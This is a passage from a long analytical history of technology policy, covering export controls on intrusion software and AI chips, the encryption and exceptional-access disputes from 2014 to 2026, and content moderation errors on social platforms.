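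Critics disagreed about where the fault lay. EFF blamed the American draft, which it thought went much further than Wassenaar required. Britain's version did not cover vulnerability reporting, or even jailbreaking, while the US draft could be read to cover both. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Katie Moussouris, who later joined the US technical team that renegotiated the text, blames the 2013 Wassenaar wording. Both have a point. The clause about technology was in the international text. British officials had read it narrowly, but researchers elsewhere could not be sure that their own officials would do the same.

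The United States shelved the draft and went back to the other members. In December 2017 they agreed to exempt vulnerability disclosure and incident response from the controls on technology. The exemptions cover information shared with whoever is responsible for fixing a flaw or dealing with an attack, if it is shared for that purpose. The United States put its own version of the controls into effect in March 2022.

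This was largely a technical dispute, and the experts handled it well. Few of the objectors wanted spyware companies to sell freely to dictators. They said the definition also covered their own work, and they could show exactly how. Many of their complaints ended when the members changed the text.

There is less evidence that the controls harmed research than the volume of protest suggests. The American draft never took effect, so most of the comments on it are predictions. Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo in September 2015, and the organizer said the company's lawyers had found Japan's version of the controls too uncertain. In Britain, a student left some attack code out of his published dissertation, citing the controls and his university's ethics rules, although EFF interpreted Britain's controls as not covering such work. People hold back when they are unsure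 what a rule means, but we can't tell from two incidents how many flaws went unreported or for how long.

### Would a definition by intended user have worked better?

Attack code is dual-use, so a definition based on what the software does can't distinguish a manufacturer using it to write a patch from secret police using it to read a journalist's messages. The obvious alternative was to control only sales to police and intelligence agencies with bad records.

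That would have spared the researcher in Boston, and it comes closer to what campaigners wanted. But sellers can lie about their customers, brokers can resell to anyone, and an honest exporter may not know who the final user is. Somebody also has to decide which governments are repressive. Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member, so the members would have struggled to agree on a list. Defining the controls by what the software does let them act together without naming any repressive government. This was useful diplomatically, but it left the hardest question to each national licensing office.

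Italy gave Hacking Team, a domestic spyware company, a broad license to export under the new controls. In July 2015, someone stole and published the company's files, which revealed dealings with Sudan and other governments notorious for abuses. Italy revoked the license the following year. The definition of controlled products covered the company's spyware throughout, and only the officials' decision about the license changed.

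Later rules depended partly on who would use the tools. The 2017 exemptions depend on who receives the information and why, and the American version depends heavily on whether the customer is a government agency in a listed country. In 2021 the European Union added a license requirement for unlisted surveillance tools when the authorities tell the exporter that the tools may be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations. This mixed approach looks better than relying only on a technical description or only on the user and purpose. Companies can use the technical description to tell when they need to ask for permission, and officials then decide based on the user and purpose, though they still have a great deal of discretion.

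### How the chip threshold works

The chip controls began with a number. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required licenses to send advanced AI chips to China, with a presumption of refusal, because the government wanted to keep China from training AI for military use. The rule multiplied the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, by their bit length, the number of binary digits in each value it works on. The result is now called total processing performance, or TPP:

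TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Bit length matters because a chip can usually do twice as many operations if each value is half as long. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit values and 624 trillion on 8-bit values. The formula multiplies trillions of operations per second by bit length, which gives 4,992 in both cases, so a maker can't avoid the limit by quoting the lower speed.

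The 2022 threshold was 4,800, just below the A100's score. The rule applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, according to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). A chip that fell below either limit needed no license under this rule. The table applies the numerical limits of both rules to four Nvidia chips, two of which came out later.

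| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Over the 2022 limits? | Over the 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |

Within weeks of the 2022 rule, Nvidia introduced the A800 for China, an A100 with slower links between chips. The rule covered only chips that met two conditions, and the slower links meant the A800 failed one of them. This put Chinese buyers at a disadvantage when training a model across thousands of chips, but each chip was as fast as an A100.

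A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that route by dropping link speed as a test, which brought the A800 under the controls. The rule kept the TPP threshold of 4,800 and added a test for performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimeters. Baker McKenzie describes this addition as a response to buyers who might use many small chips in place of one restricted chip. For example, three chips with a TPP of 2,300 each would total 6,900, though each is far below 4,800. If each had 350 square millimeters of silicon, its density would be about 6.6, and the 2023 rule covered any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

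A lower tier covered weaker chips. Export Compliance Daily gives the tier's two tests as a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 2,400 with a performance density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 on about 814 square millimeters, for a density of 2.9. It fell short of the first test's TPP threshold by 32 and the second test's density threshold by about 0.3.

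Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* says that Nvidia designed the H20 to meet the US limits. Selling it was legal because it fell within the published threshold. But Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around the threshold in a way that still enabled AI work, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The US government, however, did not restrict the H20 until April 2025.

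There was also a good technical complaint about the H20. TPP measures arithmetic, which limits how fast a company can train a large model, but a chip running a finished model often spends more of its time fetching data from memory. The H20 reads about 4 terabytes per second from memory, roughly twice as much as the A100, so it could be better at running models despite having less than half the TPP. Anyone worried about China running models as well as training them could reasonably say the threshold measured the wrong thing, and engineers could have fixed that by adding a memory test.

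### Licenses for a share of the revenue

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a license for the H20 after all, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Three months later the administration said it would grant the licenses. In a television interview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a "negotiating chip" in trade talks with Beijing. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed sales of such chips to China.

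The government then moved to allow sales of a much stronger chip, the H200. After a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 his administration began considering applications case by case, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The H200's TPP is 3.3 times the threshold and 6.7 times that of the H20. The new policy covered chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, narrowly qualified.

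This time the government took its share as a 25% tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia had to bring them into the United States before sending them to China. The detour had some security purpose, since the rules required an American laboratory to test the chips. It also made the government's share easier to defend legally, because a tariff is a tax on imports. The 15% deal had looked legally doubtful because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control statute forbids fees for license applications.

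Few H200s reached China at first. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. In August, China let in a limited number under its own import licenses. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put the US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, with most of the chips required to stay outside the mainland. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting China's approval.

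Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips to China in the quarter ended October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. Reuters reported that she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

### A bargaining position, or a control that adapts?

In September 2026, Senate Minority Leader Charles Schumer accused Trump of having "negotiated away our export controls". A White House spokesman replied that the administration ran the most rigorous export-control regime in modern history and that Democrats had let critical technology flow overseas under Biden. Both statements are in Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

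If the controls followed only the technology, they should have changed when chips changed or when officials learned something new about how China used them. The 2023 revision fits that description well, because the bureau closed a gap that Nvidia had found and did so without trading concessions with China. The April 2025 order against the H20 also fits fairly well, given the chip's memory.

The July 2025 reversal is hard to explain as a security decision, because the H20 chip had not changed since April and Bessent said openly that the government had used it in trade negotiations. The revenue share is even harder to explain that way, since paying 15% of the price to the US Treasury does not make a chip less useful to an army. The government did something similar with a September 2025 rule that extended its restrictions on listed foreign companies to their subsidiaries. It suspended the rule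 that November as part of a trade truce with China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps it suspended until January 10, 2027. The suspension does not remove any security risk the subsidiaries posed.

The administration's defenders have better arguments than this record suggests. Chips improve quickly, so a fixed threshold will eventually block products that matter little. By the time Washington allowed the H200, Nvidia was selling the B200, with a TPP of about 36,000. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years that leaving the Chinese market would hurt the American technology industry, and others add that it would give Chinese chipmakers the money to catch up. Export-control law also serves foreign policy, so a government may legitimately trade a restriction for something it wants more,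 and a restriction has bargaining value only if the other side wants what it blocks.

Adaptation would justify raising the threshold as the frontier moved, with the reasons written down, and the January 2026 limits partly fit that description. It wouldn't justify requiring a payment or changing a chip's status twice in four months. On this evidence, the bureau chose 4,800 for technical reasons and the number was never up for negotiation, since it stayed the same from 2022 onward. The administration bargained over the licenses. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Kessler pressured staff to speed up H200 approvals. If true, this makes the individual reviews look less like expert judgment.

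The newest rule, by contrast, tightened controls. Since November 19, 2026, it has required a license to supply advanced chips for a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance) of computing to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it also adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for many American-owned buyers. About 760 H200 chips exceed the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. In the months before the rule, several Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s with the US government's permission.

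The rule closes a real gap, because Chinese companies had been renting abroad the chips they couldn't import. The Wall Street Journal called it "long-awaited" and, in a passage that Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) reprints, a sign of how the scandal around Huang was influencing policy. Huang had resigned days earlier amid allegations of an affair with a suspected Chinese spy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies don't usually announce this about their own regulations, and it suggests that the officials with the technical expertise were not in charge.

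### Location tracking and the kill-switch charge

An export license names a chip's destination, but smugglers can move the chip after it arrives. In 2025 Representative Bill Foster proposed that regulators require chips to report their location and to be unable to start up without a proper license, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The Chip Security Act, which he and seven other lawmakers introduced that May, focused on location reporting.

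In the strictest version, a server at a known location sends the chip a signal and times the reply, which the chip authenticates with a secret key. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if a signal takes no more than 10 milliseconds to go from a server in Singapore to the chip and back, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away and cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner. He can also disconnect the chip, in which case the server's records show only that it stopped replying.

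At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip, and pointed to American proposals to track chips. Nvidia denied the charge and campaigned against the idea, saying "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, part of a campaign for the bill of the same name, answers that the bill's text forbids all three.

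Beijing produced no public proof of a backdoor, and it had its own reasons to steer buyers toward Chinese chips. But Foster had proposed chips that would not start without an American license, which is in effect a kill switch. Inspectors can look for a hidden switch in today's H20, but the chip has tens of billions of transistors, so they can't easily prove there is none. Inspection also can't show what Congress may require next year.

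American companies at first objected to the bill on technical grounds. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's account, in which Foster says people at Nvidia told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. However, the company had announced a tool in December 2025 that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in.

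A trial on a few thousand chips would settle whether tracking works, but it would not satisfy the trade groups that wrote to Congress in September 2026. They objected, in a letter quoted by Roll Call, that "merely creating the impression" of more government control would make foreign buyers distrust American products. A tracker that worked perfectly would presumably strengthen that impression. The objection is reasonable, but the argument that tracking is infeasible had obscured it. In November the bill was still one of three on chip security that senators might attach to the annual defense act.

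### China's draft list

China proposed its own AI export controls on October 16, 2026. The draft covers 23 technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry said that most AI technology could still be exported freely and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft would exempt technology already public through papers or open-source releases, much as Wassenaar exempted published attack code.

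A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on servers overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or an app. Washington's November rule takes the opposite approach to remote use by treating the rental of time on a chip as a reason to control the chip. Each government has left open the route that its own companies profit from. The two kinds of remote use also differ in practice, because a company that rents enough chips can train and keep its own model, while a website user never holds the model. China has not yet published a final list. Until one takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

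## Encryption and access to phones and messages, 2014 to 2026

In September 2014 Apple released iOS 8, which encrypted most of the data on an iPhone with a key that depended on the owner's passcode. Apple could no longer unlock the phone for police, even with a warrant. Google announced similar encryption for Android phones. The US government had abandoned the Clipper chip in the 1990s, but officials now asked again for exceptional access, a built-in way for the state to read encrypted data.

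In his October 2014 speech *Going Dark*, James Comey, then director of the FBI, argued that the bureau had the legal authority to read messages under a court order, but "we often lack the technical ability to do so", as Tom's Guide's *FBI Head* quoted him. He wanted engineers to design in a "front door" from the start, with clear legal rules. According to PBS, he called the new phone encryption a marketing pitch, though he acknowledged that people trusted the government less after the NSA leaks of 2013.

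Greg Nojeim of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked Comey how Apple could sell an FBI-ready iPhone in Europe. Aspen Public Radio (2014) reported that Comey said he was open to discussing how companies could do more, or to Congress forcing them to. In asking this, Nojeim assumed that Apple could build such a phone but doubted that foreigners would accept it.

### The claims in "Keys Under Doormats"

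Fifteen computer scientists and security specialists answered the FBI in *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). Many of them had also written the 1997 critique of key recovery. They asked whether engineers could provide exceptional access without creating large-scale vulnerabilities, and did not object to lawful surveillance orders themselves.

The basic design resembles Clipper's. A messaging app would encrypt each message's key twice, once for the recipient and once for an escrow agent. This is mathematically possible. People object to its consequences, and only some of their objections are about engineering.

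| Claim | Reasoning | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow undoes forward secrecy | Newer apps discard each session's key, so a thief who breaks in later can't read old messages. A stolen escrow key would open them all. | Feasibility |
| Escrow permits forgery | Newer apps use one key both to hide a message and to prove who sent it. Anyone holding that key could write messages as well as read them. | Feasibility |
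| Complexity creates bugs | Hundreds of thousands of developers would have to add access features, and police would use them secretly, which makes them hard to test. | Feasibility |
| The keys attract thieves | Police want access quickly, so the agents could not keep the keys offline or split them among several holders. | Feasibility, and trust in the agents' competence |
| Criminals would switch | American criminals could get their software from Russia. | Feasibility of enforcement |
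| No key holder suits everyone | German companies might refuse products that let Washington read their data, and Washington and Beijing might never agree on an agent. | Trust in governments |
| Some states would abuse access | Somebody would have to decide which countries respect the rule of law enough to take part. | Trust in governments |

A known remedy for the forgery problem is to use separate keys for secrecy and for proof of identity, but this doubles the computation and leaves more room for mistakes. Forward secrecy is harder to preserve, because letting police read messages from the past year also exposes a year of everyone's messages to thieves.

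Abelson and colleagues had good evidence that access systems get abused. In 2004 and 2005, somebody used the wiretapping feature of a Vodafone switch in Greece to listen to about 100 senior officials, including the prime minister, for ten months. When the NSA examined telephone switches built to comply with wiretap rules, it found security problems in every one submitted. Governments kept using telephone wiretaps despite such cases, accepting the risk because they valued the evidence wiretaps produced. The cases show that exceptional access creates security risks, which is a weaker claim than saying it can't be built.

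The authors themselves thought that the greatest obstacle might be legal jurisdiction, which their expertise in computer science could not resolve.

### Apple and the FBI, 2016

On December 2, 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shootout with police. Investigators recovered Farook's work phone, a locked iPhone 5c owned by the county, which agreed to a search. Apple handed over the backups it held in iCloud, its online storage service, but the latest was from six weeks before the attack.

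The phone would have been easy to open without its passcode limits. Abelson and colleagues put the minimum time between guesses on an iPhone at 80 milliseconds, so a machine could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes and all million six-digit codes in about 22 hours. Apple's software prevented this by imposing delays after several wrong guesses, which grew from a minute to an hour. If the owner had turned on an optional setting, it also made the data unreadable after ten wrong guesses.

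In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get past both limits. Apple was to write a version of its operating system that erased nothing, added no delays and accepted passcode guesses electronically instead of by hand. The FBI couldn't do this itself because iPhones run only operating systems that carry Apple's digital signature. The order allowed Apple to restrict the software to this one phone and keep it on Apple's premises.

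Apple refused, but it did not say the job was impossible. One of its managers estimated that six to ten people could do most of it in two to four weeks. The company argued that a judge could not use the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that gives courts a general power to issue necessary orders, to make it write software that would undermine its own security. It also warned that the software could leak, and that other prosecutors and governments would demand the same help.

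The warning about leaks was weak for a single phone, since a leaked copy of software tied to Farook's phone would not run on another unless Apple signed it again. The warning was much stronger if such orders became routine, because Apple staff would be making and signing unlocking software every week. Routine orders were a realistic prospect, since Manhattan's district attorney said he had 175 phones he could not open, and Comey conceded to Congress that the ruling could set a precedent.

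Suppose Apple could have written software that would never leak or work on any other phone. Apple would still have objected to being compelled to write it, and foreign governments would still have wanted the same service. Someone who believes a judge's warrant should give access to any phone would not have been satisfied with access to this one. The answer to the perfect-fix question is therefore clear in this case, because a secure method would have removed one real objection without settling who can order what.

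The case ended without a ruling. On March 21, the day before the hearing, the government said an outside party had shown it another way into the phone. A week later it reported that it had the data and dropped its demand. The FBI had bought a way around the safeguard and did not tell Apple how it worked.

In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found no evidence that the FBI could already open the phone when Comey told Congress it could not. The inquiry also found that one FBI unit had not asked all its colleagues and contractors for help before the government went to court, and that the unit's head was frustrated when a contractor opened the phone, because the case against Apple could not continue.

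### Apple's plan to scan photos

In August 2021 Apple announced its own search system, in which a phone would check each photo against a list of known images of child sexual abuse before uploading it to iCloud.

The check used hashes, short strings of bits that a program computes from a file. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes if even one pixel changes, so a criminal could evade it by cropping a picture. Apple's function, NeuralHash, was a perceptual hash, which stays the same when somebody resizes or recompresses an image. The phone would compare each photo's hash with the list and attach the encrypted result to the upload. Apple could not decrypt any of these results until an account passed about 30 matches. Its staff would then look at copies of the matched photos and report genuine cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such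 reports.

Apple claimed that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account was less than one in a trillion per year. It found three false matches in a test on 100 million innocent photos, but set the threshold of 30 matches by assuming a rate of one in a million, about 33 times higher than in the test. At that rate, someone with 100,000 innocent photos would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one false match. If the errors were independent, the chance of 30 false matches would be far below one in a trillion. They may not be independent, because an error that affects one photo can also affect others that are nearly identical, so a person who takes 30 such photos can get 30 false matches.

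Within two weeks a developer had extracted a version of NeuralHash from existing iPhone software, and others quickly made collisions, pairs of different images with the same hash. One early collision paired a picture of a dog with a patch of gray noise. Researchers also found two accidental collisions among about 1.4 million ordinary photographs, or roughly a trillion pairs, broadly consistent with a low accidental error rate. Apple replied that the extracted version was not final, and that a second, secret hash on its servers would check every match.

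Apple's figure described accidental collisions. The deliberate ones exposed a risk that the figure left out, but they did not refute it. To frame somebody, an attacker would have needed to plant about 30 doctored images in the victim's library and get them past the second hash and then a human reviewer. That would have been difficult, and engineers could have made it harder.

That October, fourteen security specialists, many of whom had written "Keys Under Doormats", raised a separate objection in *Bugs in Our Pockets*. They too discussed false matches and evasion, but they also argued that a scanner on the phone would search for whatever was on its list, and that whoever controlled the list could add to it. A hash doesn't reveal the image it came from, so users could not tell whether the list included banned political cartoons as well as abuse images. More accurate matching would not address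 this objection, because it would also find the cartoons more reliably.

Apple partly answered this objection by promising to include only hashes that child-protection organizations in at least two countries had supplied, let auditors check the list, and refuse any government's request to add other material. The value of these institutional promises depends on whether Apple could keep them if the law of a country where it sells phones required it to break them. The prediction that governments would widen the list was also untested, since the system never ran.

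Child-protection groups had reason to welcome the plan. Facebook made more than 20 million reports to the National Center in 2020 and Apple made 265, a gap that is hard to explain by differences in their customers' behavior. Each time someone shares a known image, they harm the child in it again. Apple could also already read most of the photos in iCloud, so searching them was not obviously more intrusive than the searches other companies ran on their servers. Apple nevertheless postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022, just as it announced a feature that would let users encrypt their photos and backups so that Apple could not read them.

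### Britain's order over encrypted backups

Apple's Advanced Data Protection feature keeps the keys to most iCloud data on the user's devices. Without it, Apple holds the keys and can hand over the data in response to a warrant. In February 2025, newspapers reported that the British government had given Apple a technical capability notice, an order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 to maintain the ability to help investigators. Later that month, Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain and said existing users would have to turn it off.

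A court filing indicated that the first notice covered iCloud customers anywhere in the world, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*. American officials objected, and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. The British government reportedly issued a second notice that September. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) describes this notice as covering only British users. Apple challenged it in July 2026.

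If those reports are right, Britain's retreat had little to do with engineering, because reading a British user's backup requires the same kind of access as reading an American's. The second notice addressed the US government's complaint about jurisdiction but left British users exposed to the same security risk.

For almost two years the government would not confirm that any notice existed. On November 19, 2026, the judges of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal stated that the government had given Apple one (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). They found that the government had not shown that admitting this would damage national security, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). The contents remain secret, and in the first half of 2027 the tribunal will consider whether the notice is lawful.

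A government spokesperson then explained the official position, as quoted in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026). The spokesperson said that a judge can authorize a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that "the online world is no different". Apple had helped police for years, and the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". The spokesperson added that decisions about public safety should be made by elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies".

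The comparison with the past is a strong argument, because before December 2022 British police could obtain these backups with legal authority, and few people called iCloud unusable. Apple still holds the keys by default, and it holds those for mail, contacts and calendars even when a user switches the feature on. Apple can't plausibly say that such access is impossible, because it provides that access every day. Its legal challenge is instead about whether the Act lets ministers regulate the privacy features a company sells, and whether the notice interferes with people's rights more than its purpose requires.

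Security is still weaker, because a hacker or a corrupt employee could use the keys on Apple's servers, and British users can no longer choose to remove that risk. The spokesperson's appeal to democracy is also hard to reconcile with the secrecy, since voters could not judge a decision that ministers refused to say they had made.

### Europe's proposal on scanning messages

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law against online child sexual abuse that would have allowed authorities to order services to scan private messages, including encrypted ones. Critics call the proposal Chat Control. Only the sender and the recipient can read an end-to-end encrypted message, so an app would have to scan it on one of their phones, much as Apple had planned to scan photos.

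The Council, which represents the member states, dropped compulsory scanning from its position on the proposal in November 2025, according to an account reprinted in Tsai's *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (2025). A temporary law of July 2026 allows services to scan voluntarily until April 2028 but exempts end-to-end encrypted apps, as Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported. By June, negotiators had also provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of the permanent law.

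The EU institutions kept arguing about scanning after the question of encryption was apparently settled. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) describes a dispute over whether services may voluntarily scan the messages of all their users or must scan those of users under suspicion. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament insists on targeted searches with a judge's permission, while the Council and the Commission disagree. Testing the accuracy of the scans cannot settle that disagreement.

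Testing can inform the choice of what services should scan for. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) reports that at least nine governments want voluntary scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming, in which adults approach children online in order to abuse them. Hash matching works only for known images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection organization, calls it effective and privacy-preserving, and its long use supports at least the claim that it is effective. Detecting new images and grooming requires a classifier to estimate whether material is abusive. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 harmless messages, a service carrying a billion messages a day would produce about 100,000 false alarms daily.

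Supporters answer that a rule limited to known images will miss children who are being abused now, and that searches limited to suspects come too late when an image is the first evidence of a crime. The Commission says legal uncertainty keeps some companies from searching at scale across the EU. A coalition of child-rights advocates wants a permanent legal basis for searches that covers grooming, and France and Hungary refuse to accept one that leaves grooming out. These are serious reasons to search widely, and none of them requires classifiers to be perfect.

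Protection for encryption came back into question when a document leaked on December 1, 2026, showed that Ireland, which chairs the Council, had proposed removing the explicit exemption for end-to-end encrypted messages from the voluntary rules. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the German Bar Association warned this could permit scanning on the device. Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), a campaigner's account. The negotiators are due to meet on December 8, but a deal is far from certain.

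### When experts say "impossible"

Police and officials have long complained that experts say "impossible" when they mean "undesirable". Comey told senators in 2015 that he wasn't sure technologists had really tried. The complaint is a fair response to the popular slogan that mathematics rules out exceptional access. Abelson and colleagues acknowledged that companies routinely keep spare keys to their employees' laptops, but doubted that the practice could work across the world's devices and legal systems.

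"Keys Under Doormats" was worded more carefully than the slogan, but it also blurred the line between what is technically possible and what is desirable, even as it urged readers to distinguish the two. It called the proposals "unworkable in practice" and compared exceptional access to a requirement that every airliner be controllable from the ground, which it rejected for its complexity, cost and "massive risks". An engineer can estimate those risks, but deciding that they outweigh the evidence police would gain is a judgment about what is desirable. But officials had offered no detailed design to test, despite the paper's repeated requests for one.

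In 2018, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two officials from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, suggested that a messaging company could add a police officer to a suspect's chat without the app telling the suspect. The encryption would work exactly as before. Critics replied that users would no longer be able to trust the app about who was in a conversation, which was a good technical objection but not one about breaking encryption.

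Arguments about feasibility did delay requirements for access. Congress has not required companies to build exceptional access into phones. In Britain, the Online Safety Act 2023 gave the regulator a power to require scanning of private messages, and a minister told Parliament that the regulator would use it only where this was "technically feasible". That satisfied some critics, but the power stayed in the Act and could be used once an official decided that the technology was ready. In Europe, technical objections probably helped to get encrypted messages excluded, but France presented the exclusion as a concession to Parliament, so it could be withdrawn.

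The argument that nobody can build a safe backdoor did much less to protect companies' freedom to offer encryption without exceptional access. A government can reply that companies should then not offer that encryption, and Apple appears to have complied in Britain by withdrawing a feature. The argument also did not protect messages that services can already read, or stop the FBI from buying a way into a phone. Scanning on the device searches messages before they are encrypted, so it leaves the encryption intact.

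Defending those things requires an argument about power that would still hold if the engineering worked. The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway urged his colleagues in 2015 to accept that their work is political. The German Bar Association makes an argument about power when it says that searches of private messages should require concrete suspicion, a judge's order and a named suspect, and that mass surveillance doesn't become lawful just because companies carry it out voluntarily.

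## Content moderation: errors, glitches and policy choices, 2016 to 2026

Scanning for child abuse images targets material that is illegal almost everywhere. Social media companies also remove much legal material for breaking their own rules. When a post vanishes or stops reaching people, the user who posted it usually can't tell whether the company intended that, made a mistake or had a server fail. Companies often blame a mistake or a technical fault, while users who feel politically targeted often suspect it was deliberate.

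### From a written rule to a lower place in the feed

Moderation starts with a written policy. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which applies to Facebook, Instagram and Threads, bans direct attacks on people based on "protected characteristics" such as race, religion or disability. It doesn't protect concepts or institutions, so users may insult a religion in terms they may not use against its followers. Meta chose both that distinction and the list of characteristics, which includes age only when combined with another characteristic.

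Classifiers score posts, and Meta sets the thresholds for removing a post or sending it to a human reviewer. Meta also decides which languages get a classifier, how many reviewers speak each language, and which violations to look for without waiting for a report.

When a platform removes a post, it can also add a strike to the user's account, and strikes bring penalties. BSR, a consultancy that reviewed Meta's moderation in 2022, found that Meta could hide an account from searches that didn't use its exact name, or rank its posts lower in feeds. Meta told users about the search restriction but not about the lower ranking. Winning an appeal also cancels the strike, but users can't appeal a lower ranking they don't know about. Platforms also demote "borderline" posts that break no rule. Users call it shadow banning when a platform reduces their reach without telling them.

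The media scholar Tarleton Gillespie argued in *Custodians of the Internet* (2018) that moderation is central to what platforms offer. He treats it as a form of governance that the public should scrutinize, because companies decide what huge numbers of people may say and see. His 2022 article *Do Not Recommend?* extended the argument to demotion, which gets less scrutiny because it is so hard to see. His book discusses Facebook's removal in 2016 of Nick Ut's famous photograph of a naked Vietnamese girl fleeing a napalm attack. The photograph broke Facebook's rule against images of naked children, so a more accurate nudity detector would only have removed it more reliably. Facebook restored the picture after protests by a Norwegian newspaper and Norway's prime minister.

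The usual reply is that most errors at this scale are ordinary ones. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, gives Meta's figures for the third quarter of 2025, when it wrongly flagged more than 36.5 million items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. That was less than 0.1% of what people published, but it comes to about 570,000 mistakes a day. Even if the mistakes were random, people on every side of a political dispute could collect thousands of genuine examples.

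This reply is right about individual posts and gives good reason to distrust a page of screenshots, but it doesn't refute Gillespie. Even if each error is unintentional, the errors can still fall mostly on one group because of where a company spent its money or whose language it understood.

### TikTok's missing view counts, 2020

In July 2016, a live video of the aftermath of the police shooting of Philando Castile disappeared from Facebook for about an hour. Facebook blamed a "technical glitch", and outsiders had little evidence to check that explanation against. They could check much more of what happened on TikTok in 2020.

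On May 28, 2020, three days after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, TikTok users preparing posts saw zero views displayed for #BlackLivesMatter and #GeorgeFloyd. Many concluded that TikTok was suppressing the protests. The company replied the next day that the bug affected words at random, including #cat and #hello, according to The Hill's *TikTok blames 'random' bug after users complain they couldn't use hashtags* (2020). It later counted 225,611 affected hashtags and blamed the design of a service that processed its data stream, according to Adweek's *TikTok explains what caused hashtags to display view counts of zero*.

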